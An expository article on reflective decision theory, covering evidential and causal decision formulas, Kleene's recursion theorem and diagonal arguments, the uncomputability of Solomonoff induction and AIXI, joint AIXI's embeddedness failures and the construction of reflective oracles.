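# Reflective decision theory: whether Bayesian and algorithmic-complexity agents can reason about their own code

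## What it means for an agent to reason about its own code

Reflective decision theory is the study of how an agent should reason and choose when it must also reason about itself. Ordinary decision theory treats the agent as separate from the problem. When a gambler weighs bets on a horse race, for example, nothing in the race depends on how the gambler thinks. But a computer program that plans its actions runs on a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. Its next output is a fact about that machine, and it may be able to read and even overwrite its own source code. The subject overlaps with philosophy, mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and much of the work comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California.

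Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching pixels, and he can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. The standard theory describes Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and the action she takes is one more fact about it.

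### Expected utility and its two formulas

In its simplest form the theory has three steps. The agent starts with a prior, an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses about the world. It conditions on evidence: after observing e, its new probability for a hypothesis h is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

Then it picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

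The course notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

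The phrase "if she studies" hides an ambiguity, though. It can mean "given the news that she studies" or "if she were to bring it about that she studies", and each reading has its own formula:

Evidential: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Causal: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(A & Kᵢ)

Here A is an act, P is probability and U is utility. In the evidential formula, the Sᵢ are states of the world, exactly one of which holds, and P(Sᵢ | A) is P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A), which is defined only if P(A) is not zero. The causal formula has several versions, and this one is David Lewis's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it. Each Kᵢ is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent has no influence over which account is true, so the formula uses the unconditional probability P(Kᵢ).

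For the student the two formulas agree, because studying causes passing. They differ when an act is only a symptom of what causes the outcome. Suppose someone believes a gene causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In the course notes' version, smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstinence. The evidential score is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so an evidential agent abstains. In the causal formula, the probability of cancer is the same number c whether or not the person smokes. Smoking scores 1 − 10c and abstaining scores −10c, so smoking scores higher by 1.

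Defenders of the evidential formula reply that a person who already feels the urge to smoke has had the bad news, and lighting the cigarette adds none. This reply relies on self-knowledge, since the better an agent knows its own motives, the less it learns from its act. Philosophers have argued over the two formulas for more than fifty years, mostly through Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has either filled a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

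Learning adds the assumption of realizability, which means that the true process behind the observations belongs to the agent's hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses to which its prior gives positive probability. Prediction can work fairly well without this assumption. If the prior gives a hypothesis h weight w, the agent assigns any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that h assigns to it. The agent's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/w), whether or not h is true. For a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the sequence.

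Demski and Garrabrant note that when no hypothesis in the class is true, the agent's beliefs can also swing back and forth forever, its stated probabilities need not match the frequencies, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes can be arbitrarily bad. They add that the optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealized agent that learns by weighing all programs, assume realizability too. For an embedded agent, the true process includes the agent, so realizability would require its hypothesis class to have room for the agent itself.

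### Having the code is the easy part

It is tempting to think that the trouble starts with the agent's getting hold of its own description. A program that contained a literal copy of its own text would need a copy inside the copy, and so on without end. Programmers know the way round this. In Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. The program avoids infinite nesting by using the same string twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap. Programmers call a self-printing program a quine.

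Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computation on a program's text, some program performs that computation on its own text. By his recursion theorem, for any computable procedure f that takes a program text and a further input x, there is a program e that behaves on x exactly as f does on (e, x).

The proof generalizes the Python trick. For any program p, let d(p) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs p on the pair (p, x). A mechanical edit turns p into d(p). Now let q be a program that, on input (p, x), computes f(d(p), x), and let e be d(q). On input x, e runs q on (q, x), which yields f(d(q), x). Since e is d(q), this is f(e, x).

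Any program can therefore include the line "let e be my own source code" without contradiction. But Kleene's recursion theorem gives the agent only a description of its code. The agent may still have to do a great deal of computing to find out what that code will output.

### The program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have a universal predictor, a computable procedure P that takes the text of any program, always halts, and returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program D that works as follows.

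1. Obtain its own text, e.
2. Compute P(e).
3. Output 1 if P(e) is 0, and output 0 if P(e) is 1.

P always halts, so D does too. D's output differs from P(e) by construction, so P is wrong about D. This diagonal argument relies only on the fact that P always halts with an answer, so every such predictor fails on some program built this way.

This argument shows only that no predictor can always answer and also be right about every program that has enough time to run it. No single program defeats all predictors. The owner of P can add a line that gives the right answer for D, but a new program then defeats the patched predictor in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on endless computations, since D halts. D needs only a few more steps than P takes on it, so anyone with slightly more computing time can run D and see what it does.

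The natural design for a predictor is a simulator, which runs the program and reports its output. When the simulator is run on its own D, it starts D, which starts the simulator on D, which starts D again, and so on without ever producing an answer. The simulator never gives a wrong answer about D, but it is not a predictor that always halts.

Predicting with probabilities makes the failure less severe but doesn't remove it. Suppose P returns an exact probability that D will output 1, and D outputs 1 when that probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. Then P never assigns a probability above one half to D's actual output.

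When the predictor is inside the agent, the agent sees a forecast of its own act before acting, and the number of accurate forecasts depends on how it responds. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the construction crew will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Like that crew, an agent that always does the opposite of its forecast makes every forecast wrong. If the agent has two possible acts and does whatever the forecast says, either forecast would come true. Accuracy then doesn't settle which forecast to issue, and whoever chooses the forecast also determines the act. Exactly one forecast is accurate only if the agent ignores what it is told.

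### Three tasks under one word

Writers use "reflective" for three tasks an agent may face: predicting its own behavior, making a choice that its program already determines, and approving changes to that program.

The diagonal argument rules out a computable predictor that always answers and is right about every program, but an agent could make do with beliefs about its own behaviour and that of similar agents that are good enough to plan with. Even these beliefs are hard to form when other agents are present. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) observe that game theory lists the players of a game separately from everything else, although players in the real world are no more special than rocks or clouds. They report that modelling players and surroundings alike as Turing machines, that is, as ordinary programs, fails to remove this distinction. One way it can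 fail is that if each player works out the other's move by running the other's program, neither ever finishes.

The problem of choice under a fixed program is harder to recognize. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one act, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had selected another. Given an accurate enough description of the situation, every other act has probability zero, and the evidential formula for its value becomes 0/0. So although a little self-knowledge helped the formula with the smoker, complete self-knowledge leaves it undefined for the acts not selected.

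The standard idealized Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given deterministic program outputs on a given input. If the agent is itself such a program and knows its code and input, it therefore knows what it will do before it has compared its options. Real programs don't know every logical truth, but they can sometimes work out what they are about to do.

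If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, no act has probability zero, but most of the problem remains. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better act, the agent expects to be damaged and to pay a lot for a reset, so the better act can look worse. Another idea is to make the agent occasionally try each act at random to learn its consequences. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a random, unpredictable theft but would never hire someone who steals as a matter of policy, so stealing at random would mislead the agent about the consequences of a policy of stealing.

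The causal formula avoids the problem of zero probability in a different way. The theorist draws a causal graph with the act as one node, cuts the arrows leading into that node, and sets its value by hand. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a computer contains no such node, only transistors. The theorist can still treat the act as a single node, but it is unclear whether the model would then capture facts that matter, such as that one act takes so much computation that the machine overheats.

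Setting one node by hand also leaves other nodes unchanged, when perhaps some should change. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, the causal score is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Both programs therefore defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. Many decision theorists accept this result because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but Soares and Fallenstein do not. Either way, the calculation gives weight to cases in which one program cooperates and the other defects, which are impossible because the two programs run the same code.

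When an agent decides whether to approve a change, it is reasoning about a program that is not running yet. This successor may be another agent that it builds or itself after a rewrite. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for an embedded agent, there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. The successor is usually worth having because it is more capable, so the agent cannot work out its every move beforehand. The agent needs some general reason to trust it, much as a traveller plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to a later self.

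The Bayesian idealization also hides the difficulty of reasoning about a successor, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its successor will act rationally also knows exactly what the successor will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) model this task with agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, poses an obstacle to the most straightforward version of this model.

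Progress on one of these tasks does not necessarily help with the others. An agent that predicted its own actions perfectly would encounter the 0/0 problem. An agent with a flawless rule for choosing between two acts might still be unable to check whether a smarter program follows the same rule.

### Where the name comes from

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, listed "Reflective Decision Theory" in its *Research Areas* (2011) as the extension of statistical decision theory to strongly self-modifying systems. The institute's reason was that the existing theory has little to offer on software that regularly decides to make radical changes to its own source code. A neighbouring entry covered the conditions under which such a system's goals would stay the same. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a biographical note on the institute's co-founder, connects the two topics by saying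 that the theory would be a foundation for describing agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their code.

The meaning of "reflective decision theory" changed on the forum LessWrong. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems by lukeprog, still uses the older sense. It asks how an agent considering a radical change to its decision mechanism can ensure that the change will not lower its expected utility, and it puts Newcomb's problem under a separate heading. *Reflective Decision Theory*, a wiki entry written by radical_negative_one and later revised by other users, instead defines the term as a theory whose user does not come to regret the acts it leads to, with Newcomb's problem as the main example.

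MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains how one sense could lead to the other: an agent that starts out with causal decision theory will regret doing so, and will change its decision procedure if it can. The two senses are still different problems, because an agent might never regret its decision rule yet be unable to verify that its successor follows it. MIRI's later research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divides the subject differently, into realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (doubt about what follows from what one already knows) and Vingean reflection, which is the problem of trusting an agent too capable to predict.

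## Why Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot include themselves among their hypotheses

One way to make a learning problem realizable is to choose a hypothesis class that excludes almost nothing. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a class containing every process that a computer program can carry out. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with that class, and AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that plans with it. Both have strong guarantees for worlds that a program could generate. But no program can carry out either of them exactly, so neither can include a world containing a copy of itself among its hypotheses.

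### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads a program written by coin flips. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k). Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. If a program prints x, the sum excludes longer programs that begin with it.

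Some programs print a few bits and then hang. A program that prints 101 and loops forever adds to M(101) but not to M(1010) or M(1011). As a result, M(x) is larger than M(x0) + M(x1), and the difference is the probability that the sequence stops at x. A probability assignment that can lose mass in this way is a semimeasure. Throwing out the programs that hang would avoid the loss, but no general procedure can identify them.

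The prior is also a Bayesian mixture. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the equivalent form

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and each weight w(ν) is positive. Lower semicomputable means that a program can produce estimates of ν(x) that only rise and converge to the right value, without ever indicating how far they still have to go. The hypotheses include random processes as well as deterministic ones.

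Like any Bayesian mixture, M gives each string at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it, for every hypothesis ν in the mixture. M's guarantees follow from this property, called dominance. If a 1,000-bit program prints the whole sequence, M gives every prefix of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). A mistake here means giving the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake at least halves the probability M gives the sequence so far, so M makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

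When the source μ is random, M's expected extra logarithmic loss is still at most log(1/w(μ)). This loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per time step, so the terms must shrink towards zero. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) states that if μ is computable, the difference between M's probability for the next symbol and the true probability tends to zero with probability 1. The guarantee does not apply if no computable μ generated the data.

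### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. At step t it sends an action a(t) to its environment and receives a percept e(t), which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r(t). A hypothesis ν is now an environment, and ν(e(1:t) ‖ a(1:t)) is the probability that it returns the percepts e(1), …, e(t) when it receives the actions a(1), …, a(t). The double bar marks the actions as inputs from outside, to which ν assigns no probability. The mixture over environments has the same form as before:

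ξ(e(1:t) ‖ a(1:t)) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e(1:t) ‖ a(1:t)), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. If the agent's lifetime ends at step m, AIXI chooses the action a(t) that attains the first maximum in

max over a(t), Σ over e(t), …, max over a(m), Σ over e(m), of [r(t) + … + r(m)] · ξ(e(1:m) ‖ a(1:m)).

The expression describes a tree of possible futures, with a maximum wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the environment responds. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.6, while the right button always gives 1 in one environment and always 0 in another, each with weight one half. With one step remaining, AIXI presses left, because 0.6 exceeds the expected 0.5 from pressing right. With two steps remaining, it presses right, because it can use the result to choose its next press. If the reward is 1, it presses right again, for a total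 of 2. If the reward is 0, it switches to left, for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pressing left twice.

Dominance guarantees less for an agent than for a predictor, because it ensures good forecasts only of the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. The agent can hold a false belief forever about an action it never tries. Changing the universal computer alters Solomonoff's bounds only by a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice of computer makes AIXI misbehave drastically. This can happen even when the true environment is in the hypothesis class.

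### How far from computable each object is

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. Prediction requires the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x), the chance that y comes next after x. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise over time, so their quotient can move up or down. The conditional probability is limit-computable, meaning that the estimates converge to it, but nobody knows when they have become accurate. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate it from below, so it is not lower semicomputable.

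AIXI has to compare quantities of this kind, which adds a difficulty when two actions have exactly the same value. Their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, and no finite stage of the calculation shows that they are tied. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a margin ε of the best. This margin allows a procedure to change its choice only when another action looks better by some fixed amount, so it eventually stops changing.

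Another obstacle is Hutter's original definition of value for an agent with no final step, which counts rewards only along histories that never end. A recursive definition, which works from one step to the next, removes this obstacle.

Logicians rank uncomputable objects by the oracles needed to compute them. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given program halts. A program with a halting oracle could compute any limit-computable quantity. Quantities at the next level require a stronger oracle, which determines whether programs that have a halting oracle themselves halt.

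| Object | Level |
|---|---|
| Each hypothesis ν, and the mixtures M and ξ | Lower semicomputable |
| Conditional probabilities under M | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| AIXI within a margin ε of the best value | Limit-computable, given a finite lifetime or the recursive definition of value |
| Exact AIXI with a finite lifetime | Computable with the second-level halting oracle |
| Exact AIXI with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | Not limit-computable, for at least one choice of universal computer |

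The last two rows concern the exact agent, for which Leike and Hutter's upper and lower bounds do not always match. But even the approximate agent is one step above its hypotheses in the arithmetical hierarchy.

### The predictor outside its own class

Solomonoff's universal prior M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class as an assignment of probabilities. But the class contains no process that computes M's forecast and produces a definite output based on it.

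The diagonal argument from the previous section yields a sequence z that contradicts every one of M's forecasts, so M gives the first t bits of z a probability of at most 2^(−t). If some program of k bits printed z, M would make at most k mistakes. So no program prints z, and the hypothesis "the sequence is z" is not in the class. Leike and Hutter use this sequence to prove that M is not computable. A world with a working Solomonoff predictor in it could also contain a simple machine that reads the predictor's forecasts and prints z, and the predictor would never learn to predict that machine's output.

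Suppose we give every hypothesis access to a halting oracle. The new mixture dominates all the programs that use the oracle, and it can learn z, because a program with a halting oracle can compute M's forecasts. But we can define another sequence that contradicts the new mixture's forecasts at every step. The new mixture makes at most k mistakes on any sequence printed by a k-bit program with the oracle, and it makes infinitely many on this one, so no such program prints it. The argument requires only that the oracle give a fixed answer to each question, so it works for any deterministic oracle, and adding one always leaves the predictor one level above its hypotheses. The reflective oracles of the next section avoid this problem by answering some questions at random.

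AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI, also cannot include itself among its hypotheses. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, but searching through them all takes on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle. With l at 1,000, this is more than 10^300 times the t-step limit on its hypotheses.

### Two predictors in one world

The gap matters as soon as the world contains a second agent of the same kind. Suppose Anna and Ben each use Solomonoff induction to guess the other's next bit from the full record of both players' earlier bits. Anna wins when the bits match, so she plays her guess. Ben wins when they differ, so he plays the opposite of his guess. If the bits match, Ben guessed wrong, and if they differ, Anna did. In every round, exactly one of them guesses wrong, so over infinitely many rounds at least one of them is wrong infinitely often.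 A Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on a computable sequence, so no program can print the record of their game, even though the rules fit in a few lines.

AIXI has the same problem when it faces an opponent running AIXI. The opponent chooses its moves by exact maximization over ξ, which is harder to compute than anything in the class, so AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict them. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the condition that would restore the guarantee: a Bayesian agent learns to predict the other agents if its prior gives their policies positive probability. Without the guarantee, AIXI could still predict well in some cases. If both agents settled into pressing the same button forever, the record would be simple and each would predict it well, but no theorem guarantees that they would settle this way.

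### An agent that cannot be hurt

The formula for AIXI contains no term for the machine that evaluates it. Each hypothesis takes AIXI's actions as input and does not have to explain them. The formula also takes a maximum at every future step, so AIXI plans as if the same maximization will choose all its later actions, whatever happens in the meantime. AIXI resembles Alexei, the video-game player described by Demski and Garrabrant, who chooses his moves from outside the game.

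AIXI can still learn that the effects of its actions have changed. An environment in which the command for the left arm starts to move the right arm is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. But none of those hypotheses describes a blow to the processor that changes which command AIXI chooses.

Critics warn that a robot controlled by AIXI and rewarded for scientific discoveries might drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens. All of AIXI's evidence comes from times when it kept receiving percepts. A program that reproduces this evidence and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer it over simpler programs that continue.

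Defenders answer that AIXI can represent the end of its percepts. A semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that nothing further arrives. AIXI counts the missing rewards as zero, so it would rate an endless blank screen with no reward just as low. The dispute is therefore about whether AIXI would give such an ending enough probability before the anvil falls. Defenders argue that it could learn to do so from partial damage. Engineers could cover a camera, disable a motor or briefly disturb the processor, and give low rewards whenever the robot puts itself at risk. A short rule that accounts for many small injuries will probably also predict the effect of a large one. People learn to fear fatal accidents in much the same way.

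This reply works better for cameras and motors than for the processor. If a disturbance makes the robot press the wrong button, standard AIXI treats the press as an ordinary input, as if someone else had briefly taken over the controls, so it has no reason to conclude that its own choices are vulnerable. One proposed variant works out what it would have chosen at each past step and compares that with what its sensors show the robot doing. Interference then appears as a regular difference between the chosen and observed actions, which the agent can learn like any other fact about its environment. Engineers still have to protect the robot until it has learned enough.

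Improvements to the processor are a harder case than damage. AIXI is already an exact maximizer, so a better processor could help only approximations of it. In the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, one commenter considers an AIXItl whose outputs can overwrite its own source code. It would run as AIXItl for at least one step, wrongly assuming that its outputs do not change its code, and would probably replace itself with something useless. The commenter adds that any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment would have the same problem.

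### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

If the problem is that AIXI's hypotheses never have to explain its actions, the simplest fix is to make them do so. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history a(1), e(1), a(2), e(2), …, so the same program has to account for both the agent's actions and its percepts. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI takes the mixture's probability for the next percept, conditional on the history and that action, and plans ahead as AIXI does. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter nobody had proved it.

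In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses 1 with probability 0.9 and the reward is 1 whatever it presses. Under the second, it presses 1 with probability 0.1 and the reward is always 0. Given that the agent presses 1, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9. Given that it presses 0, joint AIXI expects 0.1. AIXI expects 0.5 either way and is indifferent. Joint AIXI presses 1 because doing so is evidence for the hypothesis with the higher reward, even though the button has no effect on the reward under either hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe it as following a kind of evidential decision theory.

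The learning problem is still not realizable. Joint AIXI uses a distribution to predict its actions but chooses them by maximization, which is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions and joint AIXI only has to predict the percepts.

In the test environment, the action is one bit, there is no observation, and the reward is a copy of the action bit. A history looks like 00 11 11 00 11, where the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The pattern is easy to see, but Solomonoff induction can fail to become confident of it when no program generates the first bits. Hutter had asked whether Solomonoff induction would learn such partial patterns, and the question remained open for six years until Lattimore and colleagues answered it.

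Their counterexample exploits the programs that hang. Choose a number n and build a string z as follows.

1. Start with the empty string and compute ever better lower estimates of M.
2. When the estimate for z followed by some bit b exceeds 2^(−n), extend z by the opposite bit.
3. Repeat, and wait forever if no estimate exceeds the threshold again.

Each extension leaves behind more than 2^(−n) of probability, so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. When they stop, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2^(−n). But M(z) is much larger, because a short program can print z. The program needs only the instructions above and the number n, which takes about 2 log n bits. After printing z, it waits for an estimate that would trigger another extension, but none arrives. For n = 100, the probability that any bit follows z is around 2^(−86), up to a constant factor, so M assigns almost all the probability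 to the sequence having ended.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with n growing fast enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings, and then write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, M's probability for the copied bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, though it never drops below some positive constant. The missing probability goes to the possibility that no bit comes next, not to the wrong bit.

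In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, this means that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards tends to zero as the history grows. AIXI's mixture assigns those rewards at least the fixed weight of the copying environment, however long the history, so joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either, because learning from actions should sometimes improve predictions.

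### What normalization repairs

If the lost probability causes the failure, one can put it back. Solomonoff normalization divides M's probability for each possible next bit by the total for both:

M_norm(b given x) = M(xb) / [M(x0) + M(x1)].

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor, M_norm, learns any computable pattern that determines infinitely many bits of a sequence, even if the rest of the sequence has no structure. Suppose a program that always halts reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If it makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, the probability M_norm gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. In the copying example, the program predicts only the second bit of each pair.

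The proof compares the programs that break the pattern with those that keep to it. Because the pattern-checking program always halts, we can detect when another program prints a forbidden bit and cut off its output there. This gives a description of a finite string that also specifies where the string ends. By an earlier theorem, the total weight of such descriptions becomes negligible compared with M along any infinite sequence, so the normalized probability of the forbidden bit tends to zero. Normalization doesn't make prediction harder to compute, because the conditional probabilities are limit-computable with or without it.

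Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to agents. If the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and the percepts never stop, the normalized joint predictor's probability for the actual next percept tends to 1, whoever chooses the actions. The theorem applies because a program can compute the next percept of such an environment from the history. Whether the same holds for random environments is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has a known bound on its speed of learning, but the joint predictor does not.

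The proof of failure without normalization shows that a harmful sequence of actions exists, and that no program could print it. But a deployed joint AIXI might never choose that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions. Those actions are difficult to analyse, just as they were difficult to predict, because they come from a process outside the hypothesis class. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the presumed failure of this design led researchers to look for a class that could include the agent's own computation.

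## Reflective oracles: consistent answers about one's own output

One such class consists of programs that can call a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that call the same oracle.

### Questions with a threshold

The programs can flip coins as well as call the oracle, so their outputs may be random. A query has three parts: a program T, a history σ of earlier bits, and a rational number p between 0 and 1, the threshold. The question is whether T, given σ as input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Suppose for now that T always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and let q be the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle follows these rules:

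1. If q is greater than p, it answers 1, for yes.
2. If q is less than p, it answers 0, for no.
3. If q equals p, it may answer 1 with any probability, and each call gets a fresh random draw.

A program can find q from the oracle's answers by binary search. If q is 0.3, the oracle answers no at 1/2, yes at 1/4, no at 3/8 and no at 5/16, so q lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each further query halves the interval. If a query equals q exactly, the oracle answers randomly, but either answer leaves q as an endpoint of the new interval, so the search still converges to q.

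This search never runs T, so two programs that query the oracle about each other can each finish after one call, whereas they would run forever if they simulated each other.

Some programs never halt, and the oracle has to answer questions about them too. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and hangs with probability 0.3. The oracle must then treat T as if it always halted and output 1 with some fixed probability q, where

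P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0).

Here q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on how the oracle divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. Solomonoff normalization would keep the ratio of 5 to 2 and give 5/7, or about 0.71. A reflective oracle may use that value but doesn't have to.

This step, called completion, turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution. It also means that a reflective oracle does not reveal whether a program halts. If a program hangs every time, the oracle may set q to 1/2, and its answers are then equally consistent with a program that flips a fair coin.

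### The program that does the opposite, again

Let D be a program that obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem and asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability above one half. D then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If that probability were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so a would be 1 and D would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so a would be 0 and D would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − a must be exactly one half, where the rules let the oracle randomize. It answers yes half the time, D outputs 1 half the time, and every rule holds. Fallenstein and colleagues give this example, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth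 for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer D's question this way.

The coin is fair only because the threshold is one half. If D queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.9 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − a = 0.9, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.1. If D queries it twice with a threshold of one half and outputs 1 only when both answers are no, then (1 − a)² = 1/2 and a is about 0.293.

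If D could find out its exact probability of outputting 1, it could still cause a contradiction by breaking the tie at one half in a fixed way. But repeated halving only narrows the interval containing that probability, and a direct query at one half returns a coin flip. Another program trying to predict D by asking the same question gets its own independent coin flip, which matches D's only half the time. The oracle is correct about D's output probability but doesn't reveal the bit in advance.

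### Why such an oracle exists

Each answer the oracle gives may affect the output probabilities of many other programs, so it is not obvious that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. The proof uses a fixed point, which is a set of answers that still satisfies the rules after we account for its effects on those probabilities.

For D alone, we can draw this on a graph, with a guess for a on the horizontal axis and the value the rules then require on the vertical axis. If the guess is below one half, D outputs 1 more than half the time, so the required value is 1. If it is above one half, the required value is 0. At exactly one half, the rules allow every value from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical segment there. The diagonal, where the guess equals the required value, crosses this segment at its midpoint. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold,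 the graph would have a gap there and the diagonal would pass through it.

Fallenstein and colleagues do the same for all programs together, using two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. Given any pair of tables, they define which new pairs are acceptable:

- The new answer to a query is yes if the old table puts the program's probability above the threshold and no if it puts it below. At equality, any probability of yes is acceptable.
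- The new probability for a program comes from looking one step ahead. If its next step is a coin flip, the new value is the weighted average of the old values for the two states that can follow. If the next step is an oracle call, the weights come from the old table of answers. If the program halts with output 1 or 0, the new value is 1 or 0.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is acceptable by its own standard. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the set of acceptable pairs to be closed, non-empty and convex (containing every average of its members). The set is convex because the oracle can randomize, whereas the answers "yes" and "no" alone would not include the averages between them. The theorem also requires limits to preserve acceptability, which Fallenstein and colleagues check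 entry by entry.

### What a program can compute of it

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to calculate its answers for some finite problems. Suppose there are n queries, and each program they concern calls the oracle at most B times, only about queries on the same list. Then there is a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give acceptable answers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by switching alone. For D and its single question, three players are enough.

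Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one full reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

1. List all queries in a fixed order.
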